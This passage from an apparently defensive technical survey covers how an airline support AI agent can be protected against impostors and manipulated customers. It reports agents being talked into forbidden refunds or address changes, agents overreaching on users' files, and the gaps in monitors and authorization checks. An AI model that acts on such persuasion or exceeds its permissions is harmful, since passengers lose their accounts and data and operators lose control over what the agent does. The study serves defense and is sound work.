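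Both designs protect a trusted user from untrusted documents. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes the input to the privileged model as the "trusted user query". In the airline's support chat, that query would come from the impostor, and the privileged model would turn it into a correct program for changing the passenger's address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that fixing the plan in advance does not prevent injections in the user's own prompt.

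Treating the customer's message as untrusted creates the same problem as putting it in StruQ's data field. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that the dual-model pattern has no solution for tasks whose required actions are specified in untrusted data.

CaMeL's labels could still help the airline, because the software could label an address as typed in the chat and refuse to send a recovery code to it. The protection would then come from the rule about recovery codes, which works much like an authorization check, and separating the two models would add little.

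Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also propose removing the customer's message once the model has turned it into a database query. The model then writes its reply from the query's result alone, so a customer asking a car dealer for a quote cannot also instruct it to offer a large discount. This would suit simple questions about flight times, but in a longer conversation the assistant needs some of the earlier messages to understand the next one.

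### Confirmation through a contact on file

An impostor can still use a logged-in session, for instance if a passenger leaves a laptop open. Before changing a contact address, the airline can therefore send the proposed change to the old address for approval. Even an impostor who persuades the assistant cannot approve the change, because they cannot read the passenger's mail.

The approval should cover one exact change. In LEANGUARD, the software ties each single-use confirmation to the action, its details and the current state of the record. The airline should also send the confirmation to a contact that was on file before the session began, because the impostor could otherwise add a new phone number and receive the confirmation on it.

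Tying confirmation to a single action matters because a user's earlier good conduct can make an assistant easier to mislead. In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) had simulated customers complete a legitimate task before attempting an unrelated, forbidden one. The average failure rate across six models rose from 39.3% when the attack came first to 56.3% when it followed the legitimate task. For two of the models, repeating the full policy before the attack made no difference.

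In Sankar and colleagues' experiments, another model simulated the confirmation screen by reading the dialogue. An audit of cases flagged by a judge model found that some confirmations had been generated incorrectly. If a model infers from the chat whether the owner agreed, the conversation influences the decision again, so the owner has to answer on a page or in a message that the software controls.

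If a passenger has lost access to the old mailbox, the airline could send the message to a phone number on file or ask to see a passport at the airport. It could also send warnings to the old address and wait a few days, though this does not help someone flying tomorrow.

### Human approval

For difficult cases, the airline can have an employee approve the action. Approval from the person in the chat is useless, since that person may be the attacker. An employee who sees only the assistant's summary would be misled by its mistakes, such as the false record of an identity check in the invented conversation.

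The approval screen should therefore show facts from the airline's systems, such as whether the customer logged in, when the contact address last changed, and what refunds the account has already received. The customer's story can appear beside these facts, clearly labeled as coming from the customer.

People also approve too readily when requests are frequent. Willison warned in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had allowed actions to run without review. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the action would do.

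*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that, across three arrangements, participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions that the system asked them about. People who had written permission rules in advance had the highest approval rate. They saw only the actions that their rules had sent for approval, so the result does not show that writing rules made them less careful.

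Support employees may do better than these participants, since checking requests is their job and the airline can train them. They still need enough time to investigate each case. If the airline sends 1% of its 50,000 monthly chats to employees, they receive about 17 cases a day, compared with more than 300 a day at 20%.

### Rules that are wrong or incomplete

An authorization check consistently enforces whatever rules engineers have written, including bad ones. *Agenra* (2026) points out that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from its policy. LEANGUARD comes with a mathematical proof that the program follows its formal rules, but the proof does not show that engineers translated the company's policy into those rules correctly, and it assumes that the records supplied to the check are accurate.

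Code that checks an agent's actions can wrongly block honest customers. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a model wrote code to check an airline agent's actions against the company's policy. The first version wrongly flagged 11.3% of correct changes to the database. In one kind of bug, the code treated an error message about a missing user as a user's record. After one round of repairs, based on cases from other tasks, the false alarm rate fell to 1.4%.

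Replaying old conversations against a new rule can reveal such errors, but it can also make a sensible rule look harmful. *NOMOS* (2026) tested a rule that required fresh confirmation for every change an airline agent made. In recorded conversations that had ended well, the rule would have blocked five of the six bookings, mostly because agents had used one confirmation for two changes. In live tests with the full set of rules, agents adapted after a refusal, and task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. The improvement was statistically significant only when the researchers required success in two to four runs of the same task.

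Other errors let attacks through. Hashemi Rad and colleagues wrote checks that applied a retailer's policy to the details of the proposed call, the database and earlier tool results. These checks lowered the average failure rate from 39.3% to 30.9%, a much smaller improvement than in the LEANGUARD tests. They could miss violations evident only in the dialogue. The failure rate overstates the rate of forbidden actions because it also includes cases where the agent resisted the attack but did not complete a legitimate request that followed.

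The retailer's checks also had to let legitimate changes through, while the agents in the LEANGUARD attack tests had no permission to change anything. An operator who looks only at the attack success rate could credit well-designed rules for safety that comes from read-only access.

### Refunds that depend on a story

An airline's software can check its records to catch some of the false claims customers make to get undeserved refunds. In Nakash and colleagues' airline tests, which covered only 20 scenarios, attackers who had studied the policy got a forbidden result in 70.0% of runs against GPT-4o. Simulated customers who made the same requests without a strategy succeeded in 42.5%. One suggested strategy was to claim to have bought insurance, which software could check against the reservation.

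An application cannot use records to verify other claims, such as the missed funeral, and a check on the payment itself may not establish whether it is justified. At Level 4 of APort Vault, the models requested payments in 79.4% of runs, almost always to the approved recipient. The policy allowed documented transfers to that recipient, so the check let nearly all of them through, and Uchibeke did not assess whether they were justified. A similar check would allow a refund to the customer's own card even if the customer's story was false.

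Software can still limit the total loss. Suppose the airline lets the assistant grant each verified customer one goodwill refund a year of up to 50 euros, with a total budget of 20,000 euros a month. Even if every customer deceives the assistant, the airline loses at most 20,000 euros a month on these refunds. Once the budget runs out, an employee has to handle the remaining requests, so dishonest customers can delay honest ones.

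### Harm without a tool call

A check on tool calls cannot stop harm that consists only of words. When the attacker's goal was harmful text, attacks succeeded in 30.2% of the customer-service and travel runs with LEANGUARD and 41.0% without it. In the medical tests, five kinds of direct attack, including attempts to manipulate a diagnosis or make the agent ignore an allergy, still succeeded in 21.4% to 37.0% of runs.

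For identity data, such a check has to happen no later than the lookup, because the model can disclose a record already in its context without making another tool call. AirGapAgent takes the more reliable approach of keeping unnecessary data away from the model that talks to the customer. The airline could also compare each reply with the stored values that the customer isn't allowed to see. That would catch an exact birth date but could miss a remark that the passenger turned 40 last Tuesday.

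Restricting the assistant to the logged-in customer's bookings does not remove this risk, because a booking often contains data about other people. Someone who once booked a holiday with a former partner might log in with their own password and ask for the partner's current address. The restriction would not block this request, because the booking belongs to the customer. To prevent the disclosure, the lookup tool has to treat each passenger's details separately and leave out the partner's address.
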